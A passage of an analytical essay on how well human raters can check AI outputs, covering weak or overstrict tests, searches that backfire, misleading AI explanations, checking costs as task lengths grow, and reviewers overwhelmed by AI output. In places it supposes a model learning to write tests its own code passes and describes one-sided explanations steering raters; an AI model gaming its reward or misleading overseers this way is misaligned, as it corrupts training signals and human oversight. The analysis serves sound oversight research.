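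Fakhoury and colleagues suspect that some people would also have accepted 3 if the tool had proposed it. Their participants rejected the wrong outputs they saw, but these were fairly obvious. For example, one test treated a capital letter as valid in a task that allowed only lowercase.

*Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (2026) gives more reason for doubt. In its experiment, 86 Python programmers judged assertions, which are statements about what must hold when a program runs. They judged 74% of the correct assertions accurately but only 49% of the incorrect ones, and were about equally confident in both. If every misjudged incorrect assertion counts as an approval, the false positive rate was 51%, no better than chance. Poor explanations lowered accuracy and raised confidence. An assertion often covers many inputs, which makes it harder to judge than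 a single example, so developers who want raters to confirm tests should prefer small, concrete cases.

If the same model writes the program and the tests, and training rewards it for approval, it could learn to propose tests that its own programs pass. Neither experiment addresses this risk. Tests from a separate model would reduce it, but someone would still have to judge whether the expected output is right, because running a test shows only whether the program produces that output.

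### Faults that running the code does not show

Many wrong answers about programming contain code that works. In *Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?*, Kabir, Udo-Imeh and colleagues (2023) collected answers from ChatGPT, then based on GPT-3.5, to 517 questions from the programming forum Stack Overflow. They found errors in 52% of the answers. Of these faulty answers, 54% had a conceptual error, typically a misunderstanding of the question, 36% had a factual error, and only 28% had faulty code. The categories overlap, but the figures suggest that running the code would have missed many of the errors. If a rater misunderstands the question in the same way as the model, the program will also pass the tests the rater writes.

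Faulty code often runs without an error message. Only 2% of the code errors were in syntax, which the computer reports automatically. Another 48% were logic errors, which may show up only on certain inputs. A further 39% were misuses of existing software libraries, including calls to functions that don't exist, which a single run would often reveal.

Kabir and colleagues then asked 12 programmers, most of them students, to judge ChatGPT's answers alongside human ones. The programmers could run code wherever they liked and search the web, but they could not use ChatGPT or look up the question on Stack Overflow. They overlooked 39% of the incorrect answers, even though each programmer tested code from at least one answer. They judged two answers per question and covered five questions in 20 minutes on average, or about two minutes per answer.

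Seven of the 12 participants said that logical explanations and readable, comprehensive solutions had led them to believe a wrong answer. Six blamed their lack of expertise, but the researchers found no significant link between knowing a topic and spotting the errors. With so few people, a moderate link could easily have gone unnoticed. Participants often missed errors when checking would have meant running code or reading long documentation. Like the results of Ferdowsi and colleagues, this suggests that people use a tool less when it takes effort.

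One way to reduce the effort is to have a model explain what happened when the program ran. *Beyond the Traceback* (2026) tested this by having a model rewrite Python's error messages in plainer language. Participants found the new messages more readable and less demanding, but did not reliably do better on objective measures. Rewriting also lets the model's wording influence how raters judge the results of running the code, the one kind of evidence that was free of such influence. Raters who see the original message next to the explanation can at least compare the two.

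### When the tests themselves are wrong

A test suite can be so weak that wrong programs pass, which raises the false positive rate of anyone who relies on it. It can also be so strict that correct programs fail, but these are false negatives, which the false positive rate doesn't count.

Professional test suites have both faults. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 repair tasks from real software projects, each with tests that decide whether a repair counts as correct. Three experts reviewed each task before OpenAI published the set in 2024. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that at least six engineers examined each of 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently. They found serious flaws in the tests or the task description in 82 of these (59.4%), about a sixth of the whole set.

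Most of these flaws made the tests too strict. In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required implementation details that the description did not specify. For instance, one suite imported a function named "get_annotation", which the description never mentioned, so a correct repair without a function of that name failed. In a further 18.8%, the tests checked for features beyond those in the description. One task described a single fault in a mathematical function, but its tests came from a repair that fixed three.

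The audit was very unlikely to find tests that were too weak, because it covered only tasks that a capable model often failed. A wrong program that passes a weak test looks like a success, so nobody has an obvious reason to investigate it.

A later audit, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, did find weak tests. It covered the 731 public tasks of SWE-bench Pro, which OpenAI had recommended as a replacement but no longer recommends. An automated review with a final human check judged 27.4% of the tasks broken, and engineers who reviewed them separately judged 34.1% broken. The engineers named weak tests as the main problem in 9.4% of all tasks, compared with 4.1% in the automated review. Both reviews looked closely only at the 286 tasks that an initial filter had flagged, so weak tests may be more common than either figure suggests.

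Longer test suites catch more incorrect programs, but they can also reject more correct ones unless someone checks the failures. If each test independently has a 2% chance of wrongly failing a correct program, that program passes three tests 94% of the time but 34 tests only 50% of the time. The same 34 tests would catch nearly every program that is wrong on 10% of inputs.

A human rater can spot a test that demands something the task didn't more easily than an automatic reward can. A failed test comes with a particular input and output, and the rater can ask whether the task required that output. An automatic reward penalises the correct program, and it may favour a model that happens to know the unstated requirement. In an example from OpenAI, the tests for one task required a parameter called "edit_only" that the description did not explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2's written reasoning shows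 that it recalled the parameter from the software's release notes.

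## Does searching the web protect raters of factual answers?

Raters can check a factual answer by searching the web. The model's wording can't change what is on a web page, but it can influence which page the rater finds, and that page may be wrong. Searching protects raters only if they check the false part of the answer, write a query that brings up good sources, recognise which sources to trust, and read until they find what settles the question.

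A misleading output can interfere with the first step by surrounding an error with true details. *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) used the claim that Joe Torre managed the New York Yankees, led them to four World Series titles, and ranks third in baseball history with 2,326 wins. Only the ranking is false; he was fifth. A rater who looks up the titles or the number of wins will find confirmation and may approve the whole sentence.

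Software can suggest claims to check, but it may miss some that matter. In *Fact-Check Your Information (FYI)* (2026), 22 people fact-checked data-driven articles with the help of AI. Of the 161 claims they highlighted, the AI had detected 88 and they had added the other 73 themselves. Two participants investigated only claims the AI had detected. Sessions averaged 24 minutes and six verdicts, or about four minutes per verdict. At that rate, a rater with a long answer and little time has to leave most of it unchecked.

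### How a false claim shapes the search

*Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity* (Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues, 2023) provides striking evidence that searching can backfire. In five experiments between late 2019 and late 2021, Americans judged whether popular news articles were true, and their judgments were compared with those of professional fact-checkers. The first and last experiments compared people who were asked to search online before judging with people who were not. In the other three, people judged an article, searched online, and judged it again.

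| Experiment | Change in share of false articles rated true | Change in share of true articles rated true |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Separate groups, recent news | +5.7 points | +7.2 points |
| 2. Same people before and after, recent news | +7.1 points | +2.1 points |
| 3. As 2, but months after publication | +6.6 points | +4.7 points |
| 4. As 2, COVID-19 articles only | +6.7 points | +3.0 points |
| 5. Separate groups, Google searches recorded | +10.7 points | +15 points |

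In the first experiment, the false positive rate rose from roughly 30% to 36%. In the second, 17.6% of people who had correctly called an article false changed their answer to "true" after searching, while 5.8% of those who had wrongly called it true changed to "false".

Searching also made people more likely to believe true articles, although chance could explain the increases in experiments 2 and 4. Both kinds of belief could rise because participants had a third option, "could not determine", and searching made some of them confident enough to choose true or false instead. In the two experiments with separate groups, belief in true articles rose somewhat more than belief in false ones. Searching in those experiments therefore raised the false positive rate but did not clearly make people worse at telling true from false.

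Aslett and colleagues attribute the effect to data voids, topics on which a search engine has little reliable material to return. Disreputable sites often reuse one another's stories, and reputable ones may never cover them, so someone who searches for such a story finds several pages that seem to confirm it. In the fifth experiment, a browser extension recorded the first ten Google results. When people searched about a false article, 38% saw at least one site that NewsGuard, a service that rates news sites, considered unreliable. For true articles, 15% did.

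The wording of the query greatly affected how often a search returned unreliable sites. When people pasted in the headline or web address of a false article, 77% of their searches returned an unreliable site, compared with 21% of other searches. When the article itself was excluded from the results, the figures were 57% and 18%. One article claimed that the United States faced an "engineered famine". Of the searches that contained both words, 63% returned an unreliable site, while none of those with "famine" but not "engineered" did.

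A supporting page is good evidence only if wrong answers rarely have one. Suppose half of all answers are wrong, and a rater finds a supporting page for 90% of the correct answers and a share f of the wrong ones. An answer with a supporting page is then correct with probability

0.9 / (0.9 + f).

If a neutrally worded query finds support for 20% of the wrong answers, a supported answer has an 82% chance of being correct. If the rater copies the query from the output and it finds support for 60% of the wrong answers, that chance drops to 60%. A misleading output can thus weaken the check by supplying the rater's search terms.

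This mechanism is plausible, but the experiments don't establish it. They didn't assign people to good or bad search results, so those who saw bad ones may have differed in other ways. For instance, people with lower digital literacy were more likely to paste in the headline. Copied queries also made up only about 9% of the total, so they account for about a quarter of the searches that returned an unreliable site. People whose results all came from highly rated sites were neither more nor less likely to believe false articles than the group that didn't have to search, so even good results provided no measurable protection.

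Paying people to search does not prevent the effect. The participants in the fifth experiment were workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk with good records, and they had to search to earn their full pay. However, 62% of those who started in the search group dropped out, against 20% in the other group, so the people who remained may have been unusual. Participants were also told to look for the best evidence they could find, but to use a source they didn't trust if they found nothing better, which could have contributed to the effect. A further experiment with different instructions produced similar effects.

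Popular false news stories differ from the material a rater usually checks because they have publishers who want people to find them. A date or quotation that a model has just invented normally has no websites to back it up, so a search for it is more likely to find nothing than to find false support. Searching is more likely to mislead the rater when the model repeats a common misconception, or when it has searched the web itself and taken the error from a page that the rater will also find. A developer can also train raters to use neutral queries and give them a list of acceptable sources, help that a one-off survey participant doesn't get.

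Searching doesn't always raise belief in falsehoods, even outside paid rating. In *COVID-19 misinformation on YouTube*, 104 people judged the credibility of misleading videos before and after an internet search. Their average rating of the content's credibility fell from 2.2 to 1.9 (higher means more credible). More reliable material may have been available about these videos than about the articles in Aslett and colleagues' experiments, though their COVID-19 experiment shows that searching can raise belief in falsehoods even on a well-covered topic.

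### Reading the passages or reading an explanation

A rater can save time by letting a model read the sources and explain what they show. Si and colleagues compared this with reading the sources directly. Their 80 crowdworkers, 16 in each of five groups, judged 20 claims each without a time limit. Half of the claims were false, and all came from a game in which people write claims to fool others. Checking each claim required at least two sentences from Wikipedia.

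The passages were the ten Wikipedia paragraphs that a retrieval program ranked as most relevant. The explanations came from ChatGPT (GPT-3.5), which was given the same paragraphs and judged 78% of the claims correctly. Participants who saw only the claim were right 59% of the time, compared with 73% for those who read passages and 74% for those who read explanations. On these figures alone, the explanations look like the better tool, because participants spent 1.01 minutes per claim with them and 2.53 minutes with the passages.

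| What participants saw | Accuracy when ChatGPT was right | Accuracy when ChatGPT was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 61% | 49% |
| Passages | 79% | 54% |
| Explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Explanations for both sides | 73% | 56% |
| Passages and explanation | 87% | 43% |

When ChatGPT was wrong, people who read its explanation did worse than people who saw no evidence. They agreed with 65% of its wrong verdicts, while people who saw only the claim gave the same wrong verdict 51% of the time. The verdict and explanation together therefore raised the error rate by 14 percentage points.

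Access to the passages did not remove the explanation's influence. People agreed with ChatGPT's wrong verdict 46% of the time with passages alone and 57% of the time with passages plus the explanation. The passages made mistakes less common, but the explanation still raised agreement by 11 points, compared with 14 points without passages. Each group made only about 70 judgments on claims that ChatGPT got wrong, so the difference between those two increases means little. Participants given both the passages and the explanation apparently did read the passages, since they took 2.7 minutes per claim.

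When people who saw only the explanation rejected a wrong verdict, it was most often because the explanation contradicted itself. In one case, ChatGPT said that a claim about where a judge died and was buried was false, then gave details that confirmed it. RLHF removed this kind of clue from the arguments in Wen and colleagues' reading task. People who also had the passages mostly relied on them instead, and a better-written explanation can't change what the passages contain.

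GPT-3.5 is an old model, but a newer experiment found much the same pattern. In *To Believe or Not To Believe*, Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) had 162 people check facts that an AI had supposedly extracted from three popular-science articles on threatened animals. About 30% of the answers were wrong, and the researchers had edited them to resemble the correct ones in format and detail. One group could open the whole article, another saw three passages from it, and a third saw an explanation by a language model. The last two columns below are calculated from the reported accuracy and approval rates, assuming that exactly 30% of the answers were wrong.

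| What the rater saw | Time per correct verdict | Accuracy | Wrong answers approved | Correct answers approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 45.8 seconds | 85.7% | about 26% | about 91% |
| Three passages | 33.0 seconds | 83.1% | about 19% | about 84% |
| Explanation | 25.4 seconds | 80.8% | about 60% | about 98% |

The differences in overall accuracy were not statistically significant, but the false positive rate was more than twice as high with explanations as with the full article. This is hard to see in overall accuracy because most of the answers were correct and the explanations led people to approve nearly all of those. The third group's verdicts would make poor training data because they would reward most of the wrong answers.

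The explanations in this experiment were more misleading than an honest assistant's would be. Irons and colleagues instructed the model to justify each answer, though it sometimes argued against wrong ones anyway. But they told participants that a different AI would check each answer and say whether it thought it was correct. The result shows what happens when raters mistake a one-sided argument for an independent check, which could also happen if a developer used a related model as the checker.

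The program selected passages by looking for words from the AI's answer, much as people in Aslett and colleagues' study copied a headline into Google. This did not raise the false positive rate here. The program could search only the article on which the answer depended, so a query based on a wrong answer brought up passages that failed to support it. On the open web, the same query could have found a page that repeats the error. Confining the search to a trusted source therefore removes much of the risk of a badly worded query. However, raters with passages also rejected more of the correct answers, probably because three paragraphs did not always contain the support.

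### Evidence with and without a verdict

Google DeepMind tested AI assistance on a task that closely resembles commercial rating. For *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), Jain, Bridgers and colleagues collected 1,918 sentences from answers that Gemini had given to users in late 2023 and early 2024. Three trained fact-checkers judged each sentence, and their majority verdict was the gold label. Raters were assigned single sentences, so they mostly didn't have to choose what to check, though a sentence can still contain several claims.

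Raters recruited online could freely research the sentences on the web. In the first round, they were right 75.1% of the time. A fact-checking assistant based on Gemini 1.5 Pro, which searched the web, picked out quotations, and reasoned from them to a verdict, was right 87.7% of the time. But on the 280 sentences where the assistant was least confident, it was right only 60.5% of the time, and raters did better.

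The researchers then gave separate groups of raters different parts of the assistant's work. The results for those 280 sentences are below, with the figure marked "about" calculated from the others.

| What the assistant showed | Accuracy overall | When its verdict was right | When its verdict was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and selected quotations | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
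| The same, with reasoning and verdict | 69.8% | 86% | about 45% |

Quotations without a verdict helped raters when the assistant was right and did not harm them when it was wrong. Adding the reasoning and the verdict helped raters more when the assistant was right, but harmed them so much when it was wrong that the overall gain was no longer statistically significant. The raters had read warnings that the assistant could be mistaken. The errors counted here include rejections of accurate sentences as well as approvals of false ones, so the error rates are not false positive rates.

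Search results without selected quotations did not clearly improve accuracy (68.7%), presumably because raters could find similar results themselves. Selecting the relevant sentences did help. Every group had web search, so the experiment doesn't measure the benefit of web search itself. Showing raters a case for each verdict prevented over-reliance but left accuracy at 64.9%. The cases were long, and raters may have ignored them.

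Every form of assistance slowed raters down, unlike the explanations in Si and colleagues' experiment, which saved time. Across the ten groups, raters completed about 14 sentences an hour. The slower pace alone does not explain why the quotations helped, because raters who saw only search results took longest and did not benefit. A bonus that doubled the hourly pay of raters who reached 80% accuracy did not significantly raise overall accuracy or stop raters from following the assistant's wrong verdicts.

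In a later round, many raters had done similar work before, and accuracy on the 280 sentences without assistance was 74.1%, up from 67.3%. The quotations no longer improved accuracy, and showing everything, including the verdict and the assistant's confidence, lowered it to 70.0%. An assistant that helps new raters may therefore be useless or harmful for the experienced raters a developer most wants to keep.

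Jain and colleagues got the best results by accepting the assistant's verdict when it was confident and using the majority vote of several raters otherwise. This method was right 89.3% of the time with unassisted raters and 91.3% with raters who saw the quotations. Some of that gain may again come from practice, because raters from earlier rounds could take part.

### When a search can settle the question

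A rater can easily decide when to stop searching if a source states the answer outright. *User-Centric Evidence Ranking for Attribution and Fact Verification* (2026) models checking as reading evidence one piece at a time until there is enough to support or refute the claim. It warns that a poor ordering can make the evidence look more or less connected to the claim than it is. A rater who stops at the first page that seems to agree will miss any correction in later results.

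It is harder for raters to know when to stop searching if the evidence is missing. In Si and colleagues' experiment, the ten passages contained everything needed to check 81.5% of the claims, and people did much worse on the rest. One participant found mentions of only a couple of Bee Gees tours, but still accepted the false claim that the band had toured eleven times. More reading would have helped only if it had led to a full list of tours. A developer can let raters answer "not found" in such cases and check those claims more closely, instead of counting the answer as partial approval.

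The kind of answer matters too. In exploratory comparisons by Irons and colleagues, all three groups were about equally accurate on short answers, such as where a study took place. On lists and summaries, such as a study's main finding, raters with the full article were significantly more accurate than those with an explanation. To check a summary, the rater must compare it with many parts of a text, and a short passage can support one part of the summary while the rest is wrong.

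Even experts sometimes disagree about what the sources show. The professional fact-checkers employed by Aslett and colleagues agreed only moderately (0.42, where 1 is perfect), and searching raised participants' belief in false articles most when the fact-checkers disagreed most about them. Some of these articles may have been labeled false on doubtful grounds, so the participants who believed them may not have been misled.

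Search is most useful for checking a claim that a short passage in a reliable source can confirm or contradict, such as a date, a place or the wording of a quotation. It helps least when finding or understanding the source takes training. In GPQA, people from outside a question's field answered only about a third of the questions correctly, despite unrestricted web access. A rater without the relevant training may read a quotation from a chemistry paper and still be unable to tell whether it supports the answer.

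## How fast does the cost of careful checking grow as tasks get longer and harder?

Raters are more accurate when they have more time with the source, but that time costs money. When creating QuALITY, Pang and colleagues paid two groups of readers to judge the same questions. Hurried readers, who had 45 seconds per question, received $2.25 for ten questions plus an average bonus of $1.03, or about $0.33 per judgment. Unhurried readers, who read the whole text, received $6.50 for twenty questions plus an average bonus of $8.13, or about $0.73 per judgment, a little over twice as much.

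The unhurried price is so low because twenty questions shared one reading. Let R be the time it takes to read the source, j the time it takes to judge one answer after that, and n the number of answers that depend on the same source. Then

time per judgment = R / n + j.

If reading took 20 minutes of a 55-minute session, each question took another 1.75 minutes. The readers earned an average of $15.96 an hour, and at that rate the cost depends heavily on n.

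| Questions sharing one reading | Minutes per judgment | Cost per judgment |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21.75 | $5.79 |
| 5 | 5.75 | $1.53 |
| 20 | 2.75 | $0.73 |
| 100 | 1.95 | $0.52 |

If raters did a separate reading for each question, the reading alone would cost about $5.30 per question, sixteen times the price of a hurried judgment. Pang and colleagues collected three or five unhurried judgments for each gold label, which cost $2.19 to $3.66 per question. They spent $9.10 per question in total, including question writing, hurried judgments and discarded questions.

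Asking one rater to judge several attempts at the same task saves a smaller share of the work when the outputs are long. The rater can read the instructions and reference files once, but still has to read every attempt. If an AI agent works for hours on a program or a report, those attempts make up most of the reading.

### The bill for long tasks

The checking ratio is the time needed to check an output properly, divided by the time a skilled person needs to do the task. At a ratio of 0.25, an hour's work takes 15 minutes to check. The cost of a set of labels is then

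cost = number of labels × hourly wage × checking ratio × task length.

The table assumes 10,000 labels, slightly more than the 8,525 verdicts used to train Wen and colleagues' task-specific reward model. It also assumes a ratio of 0.25 and an illustrative wage of $100 an hour.

| Task length | Checking time per output | Expert hours in total | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 15 minutes | 2,500 | $250,000 |
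| 16 hours | 4 hours | 40,000 | $4 million |
| 160 hours | 40 hours | 400,000 | $40 million |

A large developer could probably afford the checking in the last row, but 400,000 hours is a year's full-time work for about 200 people. Finding enough suitable raters may be harder than paying them, because expertise protects raters from being misled mainly on topics they know.

Published figures for expert wages vary. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), an OpenAI study of professional work in 44 occupations, used median wages for each occupation, which come to roughly $47 to $54 an hour. It notes that this probably understates the market price of its experts, who averaged 14 years' experience. *PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) assumed $100 an hour for machine-learning experts. The choice of wage matters less than it seems, because halving the wage offsets only one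 doubling of task length.

### How quickly feasible tasks are lengthening

METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, expresses a model's ability as a time horizon. This is the length of task the model completes half the time, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) gives a horizon of 60 minutes for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 320 minutes for its later Claude Opus 4.5. The UK government's AI Security Institute used a stricter horizon, the task length at which models succeed 80% of the time, and estimated in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) that it doubles every 4.2 months.

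If developers want labels for tasks at the edge of what their models can do, and the ratio of checking time to task time stays constant, the cost of checking grows as fast as the length of the tasks the models can complete.

| Doubling time of task length | Growth of the bill in a year |
|---|---|
| 89 days (METR, since 2024) | 17-fold |
| 4 months (close to the UK AI Security Institute's figure) | 8-fold |
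| 196 days (METR, since 2019) | 3.6-fold |

The differences between the rows matter a great deal for a budget. In March 2026, METR corrected its method, which lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20%, so the fastest estimate is somewhat too fast. In May it added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at "at least 16 hours" and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. The 16-hour row in the cost table is therefore at the limit of what METR can measure, and the 160-hour row is an extrapolation. If horizons doubled every four months, they would grow from 16 to 160 hours in about 13 months.

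Developers can keep training on short tasks whatever the model's horizon, and many useful outputs will remain short. But a model that succeeds at almost every short task learns little from further labels on them. At the 50% horizon, half of the outputs are wrong, so a rater who can't tell right outputs from wrong ones does the most damage there.

### Does the checking ratio stay constant?

The eightfold growth depends on a constant checking ratio, meaning the time needed to check a task divided by the time needed to do it. The best single measurement of this ratio comes from GDPval, in which experts in each occupation compared AI deliverables, such as spreadsheets, slides and legal documents, with a human professional's work on the same task. Across 220 tasks, the experts took an average of 109 minutes to review a task for the first time, and professionals took an average of 404 minutes to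 do it, which gives a ratio of 0.27.

The true ratio could be lower or higher. The task times are professionals' own estimates, which other experts reviewed, and a second summary of the same 220 tasks gives an average of 9.49 hours (569 minutes), which would lower the ratio to 0.19. The ratio could be higher because the experts were ranking deliverables, which takes less work than establishing that every figure in a spreadsheet is right. Two graders agreed only 71% of the time. When other experts re-examined GPT-5 deliverables that had lost to the human version, 23% of their ratings favored the AI's version.

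A developer who wants more reliable labels can pay several experts to judge each output. Suppose that one deliverable really is better and that each expert independently identifies it with probability p. Two experts then agree with probability

p² + (1 − p)²,

which equals 71% when p is about 82%. A majority of three such experts would be right about 92% of the time. Patwardhan and colleagues did use three graders for each deliverable. If each took 109 minutes, the total was 327 minutes, about 80% of the time needed to do the task. Real graders can also declare a tie and may share the same blind spots, so the gain in accuracy is probably smaller than this calculation suggests.

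The ratio also limits how much time a model can save its users. Suppose an expert reviews the model's work once and redoes it from scratch whenever the human version would have been better. Ignoring the model's own working time, this saves time only if the model's win rate exceeds the checking ratio, here 27%. GPT-4o won 12.5% of comparisons, so using it this way would have slowed experts down. GPT-5 won 39% and produced its work 90 times faster than a professional, but after reviewing the work and redoing it where needed, the expert finished only 1.12 times faster.

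Checking takes longer in absolute terms when the task is to reproduce research. In PaperBench, AI agents had to replicate the results of a published machine-learning paper by writing the code from scratch. Starace and colleagues found that grading a single attempt could take an expert tens of hours, though their cost comparison assumed 12 hours, or $1,200 per attempt. After 48 hours of work, people with doctoral training in machine learning averaged 41.4% on three of the papers, counting only the best of three attempts at each. The ratio of grading time to working time is therefore 0.25 if grading takes 12 hours and 0.5 if it takes 24. Both ratios would be lower for a complete replication, which would take longer than 48 hours.

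The 12 hours look optimistic, because the grading rubrics average 416 criteria per paper, which would leave a grader less than two minutes for each. The researchers had aimed for criteria that an expert familiar with the paper could each check in under 15 minutes. At five minutes each, grading would take about 35 hours. Writing a rubric took several weeks per paper and the help of one of the paper's authors, but the same rubric can be used for every attempt at that paper, much as one reading served multiple QuALITY questions.

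Starace and colleagues therefore used a model as the judge. It cost about $66 per attempt and had an F1 score of 0.83 against expert grades. F1 penalises both missed successes and false ones, and a perfect score is 1. Using a model removes most of the cost of grading, but a developer who trains against such a judge is relying on a reward model again.

Open-ended research has no rubric. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers, six days, and thousands of dollars' worth of computing. The papers' authors then graded the results as if they were conference submissions, and rejected both. Because such grading takes experts days, the study could cover only two papers.

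A few days of review is a small fraction of a project that takes months, only 5% if three days of review cover sixty working days of research. But these reviewers had already spent months on the same questions, and an expert new to the topic would have had to learn much of what they knew first. The papers were also clearly bad. A reviewer can reject a bad paper after finding one fatal flaw, but has to check everything the conclusion depends on before approving a good one. A subtly wrong paper, the kind most likely to mislead a reviewer, probably takes the longest to check.

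The papers' writing style made them harder to check. The researchers asked the agents to rewrite their first versions because they were too hard to understand, but one reviewer still found it "impossible to quickly distill what is noise and what is important". Checking time depends partly on how a model writes, which training can change, as in Kirchner and colleagues' experiment with math solutions.

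Some kinds of review take less effort, but they are less reliable. Kirgis and colleagues cite two experiments at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, in which separate committees reviewed the same papers. They disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected in a second round. The conference doesn't expect its reviewers to verify every line, so low checking ratios at such conferences partly reflect a lower standard of checking.

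If checking an output takes 0.25 · Lᵃ hours, where L is the task length in hours, then the ratio of checking time to task length depends on a. The ratio is constant when a is 1, falls as tasks get longer when a is below 1, and rises when a is above 1.

| a | Checking ratio at 160 hours | Cost of 10,000 labels at 160 hours | Growth of the bill when tasks become 8 times as long |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.02 | $3.2 million | 2.8-fold |
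| 1 | 0.25 | $40 million | 8-fold |
| 1.2 | 0.69 | $110 million | 12-fold |

There are plausible reasons for either direction. Much of a long project is trial and error that leaves no trace in the final output, so the rater doesn't have to check it. But the parts of a large program can also interact, and the number of possible interactions grows faster than the number of parts. The studies above differ in subject, standard and graders, so we can't determine a by comparing their ratios. To measure a, raters would have to check one kind of task at several lengths, using the same standard each time.

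Difficulty also matters, even when tasks are equally long. Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024), in *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, had people verify models' answers to problems of graded difficulty, including additions and anagrams. In all but a very few ranges of difficulty, people accepted wrong answers too often for human checking to count as safe. A developer therefore can't assume that raters will be reliable on easy tasks, and harder tasks may need a higher checking ratio as well as better-qualified raters.

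### More output than reviewers can read

The cost model assumes that work is checked properly, but an organisation short of reviewers can also check less. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) describes this happening at a software company whose chief technology officer had asked engineers in June 2025 to double their output with AI. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests, which are proposed code changes that colleagues normally review before accepting.

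By April 2026, the number of pull requests had grown 3.1-fold and the number of reviewers 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The median change had also grown from 35 to 61 lines.

| Share of pull requests with | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review that included a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| An automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

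Given these shares and the growth in volume, the number of pull requests that received a written human comment rose by about two thirds, while the number that no human reviewed grew roughly ninefold. The typical reviewer still wrote comments on about three pull requests a month, while the number they approved without comment doubled. Some of those silent approvals may have followed a careful reading, since a good change needs no comment, but reviewers are unlikely to have had twice as much time for careful reading as before.

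The company's usual indicators, the share of changes accepted and the share that undid an earlier change, stayed almost flat. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but note that such indicators miss many defects and gradual damage to the code. The automated reviewers may have caught enough errors to compensate, or errors may have passed unnoticed. Acceptance rates would look much the same in either case.

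This makes it harder to estimate the checking ratio from what organisations do. Review time per unit of output can fall because checking has become easier or because people have stopped doing it properly. A developer who measured only hours per label could mistake less careful checking for more efficient checking.

In a survey of developers, *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) found no evidence that using AI for review eliminates the difficulty of keeping up with review volume. The results are correlations, and interviews suggest that overloaded developers may be the ones who adopt AI review, which would hide some of its benefit.

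Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, argue that the volume of AI research is likely to overwhelm human oversight long before AI produces work that experts can't understand. They analysed leading open-source AI projects and found more code and fewer human review comments per line, with far fewer still for automated accounts. This evidence is also indirect, because fewer comments per line could mean cleaner code.

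Reviewers' own skills may also decline as they use AI. Bodkin and colleagues cite randomised experiments by Shen and Tamkin in which developers learned a new programming library. Those who used AI had a weaker conceptual understanding and were worse at reading and debugging code. If the same happens to professional code reviewers, they will need more time for a proper check even if the outputs stay the same. However, the participants were learning a new library, so experienced reviewers may lose less skill.

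### Expert answer keys also contain errors

Paying for expert time doesn't guarantee a correct gold label. FrontierMath is a set of mathematics problems that professional mathematicians wrote and vetted for Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. A typical problem takes a specialist several hours to solve, and the hardest take days. In May 2026, Epoch AI announced in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems.

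Epoch then had people review the problems thoroughly, and on 12 June it released a new version that addressed errors in 42% of them. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, it corrected 135 problems and removed 12, leaving 338. Epoch doesn't separate wrong answers from flawed wording, so the share of wrong answers in the original key may have been well below 42%. The audits of SWE-bench found similar flaws in software tests that experts had already reviewed.

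Errors in the answer key inflate raters' measured false positive rates more as models improve. Suppose the key is wrong for 10% of problems and a model's wrong answers never match a wrong key. If the model solves 60 of 100 problems, 6 correct answers and 40 wrong ones will be marked wrong. A perfect rater would approve those 6 correct answers and so appear to have a false positive rate of 6/46, or 13%. If the model solves 90 problems, 9 correct answers and 10 wrong ones will be marked wrong, and the same rater's apparent rate will be 9/19, or 47%. A developer who relied on this key would penalise raters for being right and might train the model to give the key's wrong answers.

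The AI-assisted review helped because flagging suspicious problems takes less work than solving every problem again. Human mathematicians still had to confirm the flags, and any errors that both they and the AI missed would remain in the corrected version. A gold label for a problem that takes days to solve therefore needs time set aside for checking, beyond the time its author spent on it.

### When a computer can check the proof

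Mathematics also offers the clearest case where the checking ratio can fall sharply. Lean is a programming language in which people or models can write a theorem and its proof for a computer to check. A small program called the kernel accepts the proof only if every step follows from the definitions, the axioms and earlier steps. A persuasive explanation has no effect on the kernel, and checking a thousand-page proof this way takes little more human time than checking a one-page proof.

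Two sets of results that OpenAI published in 2026 illustrate the difference. In February, it released attempts at First Proof, a challenge with ten research-level problems. These were ordinary written proofs, and OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) acknowledged that they were hard to verify without expert review. After hearing from experts, OpenAI thought at least five were probably correct. But it had also been confident about another that turned out to be wrong, and several were still under review, according to Digital Watch's *OpenAI model revises proof claim*.

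In August, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented proofs by an internal version of its Astra model for ten problems that had resisted progress for at least a decade. All ten came with Lean versions. Lean's "sorry" command lets an author leave a step unproved, and Quartz (2026) reported that it appears nowhere in the files. Anyone with a computer can repeat the check.

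Generating the proofs cost little compared with expert review. Willison (2026) gives OpenAI's figure as less than $2,000 for each problem, while The Next Web's *OpenAI says its next model, Astra, has solved ten open problems* mentions roughly $2,000 for the release. At $100 an hour, $2,000 would pay for only 20 hours of an expert's time to check a result, which averages 25 manuscript pages. Willison notes that OpenAI's figure also leaves out the cost of any problems the model tried and failed to solve.

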